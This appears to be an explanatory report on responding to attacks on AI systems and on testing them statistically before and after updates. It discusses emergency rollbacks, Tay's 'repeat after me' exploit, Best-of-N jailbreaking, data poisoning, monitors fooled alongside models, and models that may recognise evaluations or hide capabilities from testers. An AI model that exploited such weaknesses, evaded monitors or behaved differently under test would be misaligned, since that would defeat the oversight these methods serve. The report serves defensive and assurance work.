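In 2025 an Airbus A320 pitched nose-down without a command. The autopilot stayed on, the aircraft lost little height and the rest of the flight was uneventful. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a malfunction in a flight-control computer, the elevator aileron computer, as a possible contributing factor. In the worst case, an uncommanded pitch-down could put more stress on an aircraft than its structure can bear. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency order requiring airlines to replace the affected version of the computer, L104, with version L103+ before an aircraft's next flight, as EASA's *Airworthiness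 Directive 2026-0134* (2026) recounts.

The aviation news service ch-aviation put the number of aircraft at around 6,000. It described the software fix as "essentially a reverse of a recent update" that took a few hours at most, although some older aircraft needed new hardware. Aircraft without the suspect version kept flying. In the United States, the order covered 2,007 aircraft, about 550 of which might need the change, according to *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The FAA estimated three hours of work on each and skipped the usual public comment period because of the danger.

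The regulators acted after one incident and a preliminary finding about its cause. They could act this early because airlines had an approved alternative they could install within hours. If the computer had not been the cause, the airlines would have lost some flights and gone back to software they had used before. EASA took longer over the later changes. It consulted on a revised order in April 2026 and issued it in July, and the order allows other approved versions besides L103+.

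The robot firm is in a worse position because its weakness did not come from a recent update. The previous model probably learned from many of the same pictures and may miss the same shirt. If the older version fails under the same attack, that rules out rollback. The firm can check this on the test track before it changes anything.

Rollback is much more promising after a poisoning attack. If somebody slipped false examples into last month's retraining data, the model from the month before was not trained on them. The firm needs to know when the false examples got in, because a rollback that doesn't go back far enough leaves the trigger in place. An older version may also lack recent security patches, so a rollback that removes the poisoning can reopen several older weaknesses.

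### Switching off

Microsoft's Tay, an experimental chatbot on Twitter and other services, shows when a complete stop is the right choice. Microsoft launched it on 23 March 2016, and within a day it was posting praise of Hitler. CNN (2016) reported that users had discovered Tay would post whatever they said if they told it to "repeat after me". Others tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Microsoft called this a coordinated attack.

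Microsoft suspended Tay within 16 hours of its launch, after it had posted more than 96,000 times, according to the article *Tay (chatbot)*. That is about 100 posts a minute, far too many for staff to check one by one. At that rate, Tay could have posted another 144,000 times if Microsoft had left it running for one more day while engineers worked on a fix. Disabling "repeat after me" would have closed only one of the two routes of attack. Engineers can't be sure that a narrower restriction will work when attackers are using several weaknesses and some are still unknown to them. Nobody depended on Tay, so Microsoft gave up very little by stopping it.

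Stopping a system can require planning. If 1,000 robots stopped wherever they were, some would block wheelchair ramps and doorways. They should drive slowly to the depot first. The A320 order similarly permitted up to three flights without passengers to take an aircraft to a place where engineers could make the change.

### When stopping does more harm

Switching off a system that protects people removes the protection. The 2019 attack on Cylance's malware filter let disguised malware through, but the filter still caught ordinary malware. A customer who turned it off for three days would have let in both kinds. When an attacked system still prevents a good deal of harm and nothing else can do its job, this objection to switching it off is decisive. An air-defence system during a raid is an even clearer case. The National Academies therefore recommend research into ways to keep systems working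 under attack, up to and including direct human intervention.

Switching off the delivery robots would not leave anyone unprotected, but it could delay medicine for some customers, and any vans used instead would bring their own risks. Deciding whether these drawbacks outweigh the danger from a hurried fix requires estimates of each.

The attacker may also want an outage. Suppose a rival courier, or a resident who hates the robots, learns that every new pattern parks the fleet for 10 days and 6 hours. Publishing 36 patterns over a year would keep the robots off the street all year. Always switching off is a bad policy against an attacker who can repeat the attack this easily. The firm can make the tactic less rewarding by switching to the crawling mode instead of halting. It can also reproduce each reported attack before it reacts, so that a hoax takes up only an hour on the test track.

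Attackers can also target the monitor. They might make it miss a real danger, for instance with clothing that hides the wearer from both the laser and the camera, or they might set it off deliberately. Setting it off takes no skill with the robots, because anyone can slow one to a crawl by standing near it. A false alarm is mostly a nuisance for a slow machine on a pavement, but for an aircraft, switching to the safe controller unnecessarily at the wrong moment could be as dangerous as failing to switch when needed.

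This objection is decisive when one trick can defeat both the system and its monitor. That is a serious possibility for language models, whose monitors are often learned classifiers that read the same text as the model. A laser with a fixed distance rule is much harder to fool with a printed shirt, though the firm should still have a red team try to walk up to a robot undetected. Rijo reports that Anthropic's new monitoring tools blocked every case the company had described. Anthropic already knew about those cases, and it still kept its evaluations offline while it checked whether the tools were reliable.

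## Can testing show that a threshold has been met?

The robot firm will return the retrained model to full service only when tests show that it misses at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000 encounters, however the firm protects people in the meantime. The more tests this takes, the longer the robots must drive slowly or stay parked.

### How many tests the firm needs

A model that fails with probability p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The firm wants a model right at the threshold to have at most a 5% chance of getting through, so it needs

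(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

If n tests all pass, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

For a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 passes, which its ten-day programme provides in each of the eight conditions. If it stops after six hours, it has only 6,000 passes, all in the one condition it had time to test. These support a miss rate of at most 5 in 10,000 in that condition, which is five times the threshold.

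A single miss raises the requirement to about 47,400 tests. The table shows how the requirement grows as the firm allows more misses. The last column gives the chance of passing for a model that misses 1 in 20,000, which is half the allowed rate.

| Misses allowed | Tests needed | Hours at 1,000 an hour | Chance that the better model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 47 | 31% |
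| 2 | 63,000 | 63 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 105 | 57% |
| 12 | 194,400 | 194 | 82% |

The shortest test rejects many good models. A model that misses 1 in 100,000 encounters, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss in one condition and a 9% chance of doing so in all eight. If the firm requires zero misses in all eight, it will reject this model about nine times out of ten.

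The firm has to choose the number of allowed misses before it starts. If it plans 30,000 tests with no misses allowed, but extends the run to 47,400 after seeing one miss, a model exactly at the threshold passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. The chance of a lucky pass rises further if engineers retrain and retest after every failure. If they submit 14 models that are all exactly at the threshold, there is about an even chance that one passes.

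### Which tests count

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that testers draw them at random from the operational profile. A thousand simulated encounters that differ only in the colour of a coat may provide little more evidence than a single encounter.

Nessler and colleagues compare proper testing of a learned model to a randomised drug trial. They insist that no information about the test cases may reach the training process, even through the engineers' memory, so they reject fixed test sets for certification. The robot firm's short emergency test set is fixed, and it lets such information through because engineers see which cases the last model failed and will naturally train the next one on similar cases. The firm can still use this set to compare versions, but it needs fresh cases to bound the miss rate.

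A bound obtained from simulated tests also applies only to the simulator. Kroll and Berzins point out that a data set covers a limited part of the world, so a system performs worse in real use than in the laboratory. Data from encounters on real streets avoid that problem, provided another sensor records what the system misses.

If the firm cares only about the average miss rate, it can draw 30,000 encounters from all conditions in proportion to how often they occur, and finish in 30 hours instead of 240. But a condition that makes up 1% of encounters, such as snow, would then get only 300 tests, enough to support a claim of at most 1 miss in 100. As a compromise, Nessler and colleagues accept drawing critical cases more often than they occur, provided that testers correct for this in the calculation and can justify the correction mathematically.

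### Failure rates too low to test

The vision model's threshold is modest by aviation standards. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

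Finding and fixing bugs does not solve the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, programmers removed six bugs from a program and cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Testing can be practical for a system that rarely has to act, unlike a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

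Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined what a record without failures implies about the future. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. That chance is one half when s equals t. After 30,000 encounters without a miss, the robot firm could therefore expect about even odds of a miss in the next 30,000, which the full fleet would have in under four hours.

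The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute. It starts from the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or about 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

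Waymo's cars have now driven about that far. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that they had covered over 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The total has almost certainly passed 275 million since then. The distance alone does not show that the cars meet the threshold for deaths, because the calculation is based on there being none. A single death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and somebody would have to decide whether to count a death that another driver caused.

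The record is much stronger evidence about injuries, which are far more common. At the 2013 American rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 208 injuries over the same distance. The result still depends on the choice of human baseline. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises comparisons that count only paid insurance claims, or that measure driving in low-risk conditions against averages that include dangerous ones.

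The robot firm also can't show by direct testing before release that the whole robot meets its limit of 1 serious injury in 10 million trips. That would take 30 million trips without a serious injury, which the fleet would need 1,500 days to complete. The firm therefore has to test the parts separately. It needs 30,000 encounters for the vision model, and about 300 successful stops to show that the brake fails after at most 1% of the model's misses. Those stops have to take place in the conditions where the model misses people. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, because no practical experiment can confirm independence at very low failure rates.

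Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing cannot establish the failure rates that avionics needs. He argues that engineers should also consider safeguards outside the software and the repairs they make after faults appear in service. The laser brake is such a safeguard, and it lets the firm use a vision threshold it can test.

### What prior evidence can save

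The 5% in these calculations is the chance that a model at the threshold passes the test. It is not the chance that a model that passed is bad, because that also depends on how often the engineers produce bad models. Bayesian inference accounts for this by starting with a prior belief about the failure rate and updating it after each test. A full prior would assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people could justify the probabilities they chose.

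Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them. Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020) apply this method to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*.

Suppose the robot firm is 90% sure, before testing, that its new model misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000. The most pessimistic prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10% just above the threshold of 1 in 10,000, where a bad model is hardest to detect. The odds that the model is good start at 9 to 1. Since a good model is slightly more likely to pass each test, n passes multiply the odds by about e^(0.00009 × n). To be 95% sure, the firm needs odds of 19 to 1:

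9 × e^(0.00009 × n) = 19, so n ≈ 8,300.

The firm could finish those tests in just over eight hours instead of 30. If it were only 80% sure at the start, it would need about 17,300 tests. At 50% it would need 32,700, more than with no prior.

Running fewer tests is justified only if the firm is right about how likely retraining is to produce a good model. A model with a failure rate just above the threshold has a 44% chance of passing all 8,300 tests, compared with 5% for 30,000. If hurried retraining produces a good model only half the time, the firm should be 68% sure after 8,300 passes, rather than 95%.

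A miss also weakens the argument more than it would in an ordinary test. The belief that the miss rate is "at most 1 in 100,000" allows for a perfect model, and the most pessimistic prior after a miss is one that put the whole 90% on that possibility. The miss rules it out, so the firm's confidence drops to zero. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by letting the assessor add a lower limit for the miss rate. With a lower limit of 1 in a million, the firm would need about 54,000 tests including the miss, compared with 47,400 for the ordinary calculation.

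The prior often comes from the record of an earlier version, and how much of that record still applies is a separate dispute. Confidence alone is a poor basis for decisions in the days after an attack, because the firm was presumably confident in the old model too.

### Random tests and an attacker who chooses

Random tests bound the average miss rate among the people a robot meets, but few of those people wear the pattern. If 1 pedestrian in 10,000 wears it, a sample of 30,000 includes three wearers on average, and about one such sample in 20 includes none.

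Passing random tests shows that only a small share of inputs defeat the model, but that share may still contain a huge number of inputs. If one in a billion possible camera images defeats the model, a random tester will probably never find one, but an attacker can use the model's answers to search for one.

Nessler and colleagues admit this limit, although they are among the strongest supporters of random testing. They write that adversarial inputs usually come from outside the intended distribution, so random samples from that distribution are not enough to measure the risk of deliberate attack. The problem is worse for chatbots because a user who dislikes an answer can keep rewording the request, searching for a particular output just as an attacker would. Testers can measure how a chatbot responds to typical first prompts, but results from randomly chosen prompts do not predict how well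 it resists such a search.

The firm can still use random tests against an attack it knows about. The second threshold it set earlier allows the new model to miss at most 1 wearer in 200. About 600 walks past a robot without a miss would support that figure, which would take ten hours at one walk a minute. Testers should choose the wearer's size, pose, distance and lighting at random. The result would apply only to the pattern tested.

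### Measuring the attacker's effort

Testers can measure how much work it takes to find a working attack that nobody has found yet. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how many hours it needed to break various chatbots. A fuller measurement would give the share of attackers who succeed within an hour, a day and a week.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used a program to send chatbots the same forbidden request repeatedly, with random changes to spelling and capitalization. Given up to 10,000 attempts per request, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 89% of the requests and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Single attempts rarely worked, so testers who tried each request once would have greatly underestimated the risk.

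The 3/n rule can apply to attackers instead of inputs. If 20 skilled testers each spend 40 hours on a system and all of them fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar attackers who would succeed in that time is 14%. That is weak evidence of security when many people are attacking the system. If 100 outsiders each have a 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and if that person publishes the method, others can use it.

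The testers also have to adapt their attacks to the defence. A low success rate for a list of old attacks is weak evidence of security if the defender knew the list.

### Certified bounds from random samples

Random sampling can also produce a guarantee that covers every input in a stated range, as verifiers do by analysing a network's weights. In the method described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the system adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the majority answer. The 3/n rule works here because the defender chooses the noise.

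If the network finds a person in all of 300 noisy copies of a picture, the defender can be 95% confident that it would find one in at least 99% of all possible noisy copies. A theorem then gives a distance within which no change to the original picture can alter the majority answer. For 99%, that distance is 2.33 times the strength of the noise, or 0.58 for noise of strength 0.25 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

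The distance between the original picture and the altered one is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in colour values. A printed patch 50 pixels square contains 7,500 colour values, and changing each by 0.3 gives a distance of 26, about 45 times the largest distance the guarantee covers. The method therefore protects against faint changes spread over a picture, but not against the patch printed on the shirt.

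*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) presents a certificate for patches. The method covers different parts of a picture in turn, so that at least one cover hides the whole patch, and compares the network's answers. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, it guaranteed the correct answer for about 62% of pictures, whatever an attacker put in a square covering 2% of the image. This guarantee is much closer to what the robot firm needs, but a patterned garment on somebody near the robot would fill more than 2% of the picture.

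### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A chatbot may answer millions of questions a day, while its developer tests it on a few thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues estimate the risk at the larger scale from the smaller sample. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. That probability can be far too small to observe directly, but they can often calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. They then use the riskiest questions in the sample to measure how the highest probability grows with the number of questions.

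The growth tends to follow a regular pattern: each tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the negative logarithm of the highest probability by roughly the same factor. An invented example with a factor of three-quarters looks like this:

| Questions asked | Negative logarithm of the highest probability | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 8.9 million |
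| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.06 | 1 in 160 |

A developer who tested 1,000 questions and sampled each answer once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, but could use the first two rows to predict the rest. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts could work for up to 1,000 times as many questions as were tested. This is a large improvement on waiting for failures, but it assumes that users ask the same kinds of question as the testers, which would no longer be true if an attacker used a new technique.

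Forecasts of rare events depend heavily on which curve is fitted to the data. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke estimated the cost of mistakes in 25,400 sessions with AI coding agents. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total. Two curves fitted the data best. When the researchers extended them to 10,000 times as many sessions, the typical cost of the costliest session was about $10,000 under one curve and about $760,000 under the other. If an acceptance threshold lay between those figures, testers could not tell from the existing data whether the system met it.

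### When outsiders agree but cannot rule out the risk

Developers of the most capable AI models often support a safety claim with a long argument that combines test results with expert judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One of these claims is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities from testers.

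The company lists several limitations, including that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. This would undermine the sample-size calculations above, which depend on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. A model that recognises tests could pass any number of them and still cause harm after release.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Their agreement may therefore not carry over to stronger models. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's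 methods would detect a higher risk.

These two judgements are compatible. A tester who has seen 300 passes and no failures may reasonably guess that the failure rate is close to zero, but cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 100. The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

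Even with better access, reviewers cannot always tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data about how much its models were speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

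## How much of the earlier evidence still holds after an update?

Suppose engineers run an old model and its replacement on the same 10,000 cases. The replacement gets 400 cases right that the old model got wrong, but it gets 300 wrong that the old model got right. The score rises from 9,500 correct to 9,600, which shows the net gain of 100 but not the 300 new errors.

Testers could not calculate the 300 regressions from the two scores. The old model got 500 cases wrong, so the new one can have corrected at most 500, and it may have failed anywhere from 0 to 400 cases that the old one got right. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) explains that newly correct answers can offset lost ones, so testers have to compare the two versions case by case.

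A new error can also do more harm than an old one, because people have had time to adapt to the old one. If the robot firm knows that its old model fails to detect people in front of a mirrored shopfront, it can send the robots down another street. It has made no such arrangement for errors that the update introduces.

### Regressions behind a rising average

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called these losses negative flips and measured them on the ImageNet photographs. They compared two copies of a network that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the pictures. If half of those differences are losses, swapping one copy for the other would break 5.2% of all cases without improving overall accuracy. Even replacing a network with a much stronger one lost about 3%.

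Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by penalising the new network for departing from the old one's outputs, with a heavier penalty on pictures that the old one had classified correctly. In one test, negative flips fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of pictures, while the error rate stayed at about 30%. The robot firm could use this method, but it would have to exclude pictures of people wearing the pattern from the penalty, because the new network should not copy the old one's behaviour towards them.

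Recent measurements on language models show larger losses. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared the old and new versions in five updates to openly available models from four families. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong after each update, with the percentage-point change in accuracy in brackets.

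| Update | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 5.2% (+7.5) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 20.0% (+23.6) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 55.2% (+1.8) |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 6.1% (+19.6) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |

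Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but every update got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. The Mistral update scored slightly higher on the harder maths problems but failed 248 of the 449 that the old version had got right.

Some of these losses probably come from lucky guesses that did not repeat. The multiple-choice questions have up to ten options, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for this by subtracting the changes expected from random guessing.

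*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) accounted for chance by asking each model 2,000 such questions, ten times per question. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1, with the newer model doing reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. It did worse in physics, and a Qwen update did worse in law, so a user who looked only at the average could have picked a worse model for work in those subjects.

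Single runs did not detect these changes reliably. For the Llama pair, comparing one answer from each version missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it flagged were noise. A firm that tests a chatbot should therefore ask each question several times both before and after the update.

The percentages are good evidence that a higher average score after an update does not mean few regressions. They are not forecasts for a frontier model or a pedestrian detector, because these language models are all small by current standards and the updates were whole new releases rather than emergency repairs.

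An update can also make a model lose resistance to attacks it previously withstood. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls these losses robustness negative flips. The robot firm's new model might detect everyone wearing the latest pattern but miss people wearing another pattern that the old model could handle.

### What each kind of change leaves valid

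The firm can reuse a test case after any update, but it can reuse the old result only if the update could not have changed that result.

| Change | Earlier results that still hold | Results to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Added filter that blocks a picture or passes it on untouched | Encounters in which the filter never fires, if it does not delay the pictures | Encounters in which it fires |
| Lower speed limit | Vision results on stored still pictures | Stopping, crossing roads, journey times |
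| Reworded standing instruction for a chatbot | Tests of the surrounding software | All answers |
| Fine-tuning, meaning further training from the current weights | Tests of parts that do not depend on the model | All vision results |
| Full retraining from new random weights | The same as for fine-tuning | All vision results |

Engineers use change-impact analysis to decide which tests to run again. They start from the changed part, list everything that uses its output, then everything that uses those outputs, and rerun the tests for everything on the list. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* applies the idea to reliability by calculating it separately for each path through a program, so after an upgrade engineers need to measure only the paths that contain the changed component.

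On the robots, one path runs from the camera through the vision model to the wheels, another from the laser to the brake, and a third from the customer's phone to the parcel lock. When the vision model is replaced, the first path needs new tests but the lock does not.

The evidence for the brake may not hold after the update, even though the brake takes no input from the vision model. The firm's 1% figure is how often the brake fails when the old model has missed someone, and the new model may miss people in conditions that are worse for the laser. A data-flow diagram would not show this dependence, so the analysis has to include evidence that depends on the changed part as well as components that do.

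When an update adds a filter, change-impact analysis can let the firm avoid repeating nearly all of its tests. The firm runs the filter by itself on the pictures stored from its 240,000 simulated encounters. If the filter fires in 600 of them, the firm repeats only those 600, which takes 36 minutes. The firm can also tune the filter to disrupt less of the system's correct behaviour. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a similar filter for a model that answers questions about images. This filter can only make the model decline to answer, and its designers set its threshold by measuring how many correct answers it would lose on images held back from training.

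For a retrained model, the analysis saves none of the ten days, because every picture passes through the changed weights. Sheng and Lu looked for a signal that could instead predict which right answers an update had lost. On multiple-choice questions the old model had got right, the new model's low confidence was a fairly good sign. It ranked a lost answer as riskier than a retained one 82% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On harder maths and code, other signals often helped more, and no signal worked best for every update. The firm could use low confidence to decide which cases to run first, but not which to skip.

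### Reusing the cases of an old proof

If the firm has a proof about the old network, it may not have to start from scratch on the updated one. Much of a verifier's time goes on finding a set of cases that works, and incremental verification tries the old set on the updated network.

In the earlier two-unit example, the verifier tried two bounds that were too weak to prove that the network's output stays above 0.45, then split on whether the second unit was on. Suppose an update changes the first unit from 2·x1 − x2 to 1.98·x1 − x2. An incremental verifier skips those two bounds and starts with the split. The output is 0.98·x1 + x2 with the second unit on and 1.98·x1 − x2 with it off. In both cases it is at least 0.492, so it still stays above 0.45.

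If the update had changed the 2 to 1.8, the second case would give an output of 0.42 at x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 0.3, and the claim would be false. The verifier reuses the plan of the old proof, but it must check every case again.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. Their tool also drops splits that did little to help the old proof. On average, it was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch for small image classifiers and 3.8 times for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

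In 2024 Ugare and colleagues extended the idea to certificates based on random noise. Suppose the old network finds a person in about 90% of the noisy copies of a picture. Measuring that share to within half a percentage point takes about 14,000 copies. But if the old and new networks agree on all 600 random copies tested, the 3/n rule shows that they disagree on at most 0.5% of all copies. The firm can then subtract half a point from the old figure instead of repeating the long measurement for the new network.

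Both methods work best when the update is small, such as rounding the weights to make the network run faster. Training from new random weights changes what each unit responds to, so the old cases become a poor guide. For the robots, incremental verification could save time on a revised braking controller. It would help little with the retrained vision model, because the old proofs covered only tiny changes to chosen pictures.

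### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

The old model's record in service is the largest source of evidence the firm has, and engineers want to count it in favour of a replacement they believe is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much such a record can support the new system. The assessor states what the record shows about the old system's failure rate and gives a confidence, c, that the new system is no worse. The calculation then uses the least favourable beliefs consistent with those statements, as in the conservative Bayesian method for a single system.

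If the old system is known to fail with probability p, then before any tests of the new one

expected failure rate ≤ c × p + (1 − c) × 1.

The bound includes the 1 because the assessor has not ruled out that a system worse than the old one could fail every time. With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 90%, the bound is about 1 in 10. Almost all of that comes from the 10% doubt about the improvement, so the old system's record has little effect on the bound.

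A few passed tests help a great deal, since a system that always fails would not pass even one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. The upper bound on the new system's probability of failure falls from 11% to 0.5% after 10 passes and to 0.104% after 1,000. It then levels off, and after 10,000 passes it is still 0.1%, the same limit the assessor started with for the old system.

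A more detailed record of the old system can lower this floor, but some floor remains if there is any doubt about the improvement, unless the old system may have been perfect. In an example where the old system's failure rate averages about 1 in 1,000 but could be much lower, an assessor with 10% doubt can never claim a failure rate below about 1 in 9,500. With 1% doubt, the floor is about 1 in 99,000. In the least favourable possibility, the new system is worse in just those cases where the old one was exceptionally good, so the assessor cannot rely on the best part of the old record.

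Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's range of likely failure rates as the starting belief about the new one. This is too optimistic even if the new system is certain to be better, because the improvement may have turned frequent failures, which tests would catch, into rarer ones that tests would probably miss. In one of their examples, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 8 in 100,000 after 10,000 passed tests, when the safe figure is 14 in 100,000.

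Suppose the robot firm's record shows that the old model misses 1 ordinary pedestrian in 20,000, and its engineers are 90% sure that the retrained model is no worse. If the retrained model then completes 2,000 simulated encounters in two hours without a miss, its expected miss rate is at most 7 in 100,000, which is below the threshold of 1 in 10,000.

But an expected miss rate below the threshold is a weaker claim than 95% confidence that the model meets it. If the bad models have miss rates just above 1 in 10,000, those 2,000 passes raise the firm's confidence from 90% to only 91%. Reaching 95% would take about 15,000 passes, or 15 hours. Before it starts testing, the firm should decide which claim it needs.

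The 90% is also hard to justify here. Training on attack examples usually reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, so there is reason to expect the new model to be slightly worse on them. If the confidence were 50% instead, the bound after 2,000 passes would be about 2 in 10,000, twice the threshold. The argument also assumes that the new system does the same job in the same surroundings. It can therefore cover only ordinary pedestrians, because the old model's record with pattern wearers is the reason for replacing it.

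### A set of attacks that every version must pass

The firm can also store each attack it has repaired, together with a collection of harmless cases, and require every new version to pass them all. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove when repeated discovery and repair will eventually cover a fixed list of attacks. They assume that testers have at least some minimum chance of finding each open attack in every round, that they repair whatever they find by the next round, and that later updates preserve the earlier repairs. If there are N attacks and the minimum chance is ε, the probability that any attack is still open after t rounds is at most

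N × (1 − ε)^t.

With 100 attacks and a 10% chance per round, 73 rounds give at least a 95% chance that none is left.

The result depends heavily on preserving old repairs. If each update had a 1% chance of reopening each repaired attack, the firm would still close a tenth of the open attacks in every round, but the number open would settle at about 9 however long the work went on.

It also helps if a repair covers a family of attacks. If testers come across one attack at random each round, closing 100 attacks one by one takes an average of 519 rounds. If the attacks form ten equal families and each repair closes a whole family, the average falls to 29 rounds.

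For an input filter, Majumdar and Chavan turn the requirement into a rule that software can check. The new filter must block every stored attack and pass every stored harmless case. Without the harmless cases, a filter that blocked everything would satisfy the rule. For the robots, the harmless cases should include striped jumpers, patterned umbrellas and anything else that might cause a needless stop.

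Each stored attack needs a record of its conditions and how often it succeeded. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) recommends that testers report both so that others can check the repair. If an attack worked in 3 tries out of 10, one failed retry after an update means little, because the attack would fail 70% of the time even without a repair. Nine retries in a row would all fail only about 4% of the time without one.

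The stored set protects against old attacks returning, but it cannot be used to estimate the model's miss rate, because engineers know the cases and train on them. It also cannot contain attacks that nobody has found yet. Majumdar and Chavan show that when new attacks keep becoming possible, a defender can eventually cover each one and still have some uncovered at every moment.

Running the stored tests also takes time, which matters in the other half of their paper. There they model a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to how much to spend on finding weaknesses and on repairing breaches, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. In one invented example, spending on faster repair as well as discovery cut the expected time under compromise by more than half, although the chance of a compromise stayed at 58%. If the stored tests took days, they would use up much of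 that gain, so the firm should automate as many of them as it can.

### Whether a small change needs only small tests

The National Academies expect the amount of testing for each new version to depend on the scope of the changes, with later versions usually needing less. They draw on industry practice and on Project Maven, a US military project that applied computer vision to drone video. For systems that are critical to a mission or to safety, they say the operator must put any substantive update through a short operational test, or "mini-OT", before fielding it. Testers who know the original system run the new version under realistic conditions, in the field or in simulation, as quickly as those conditions allow.

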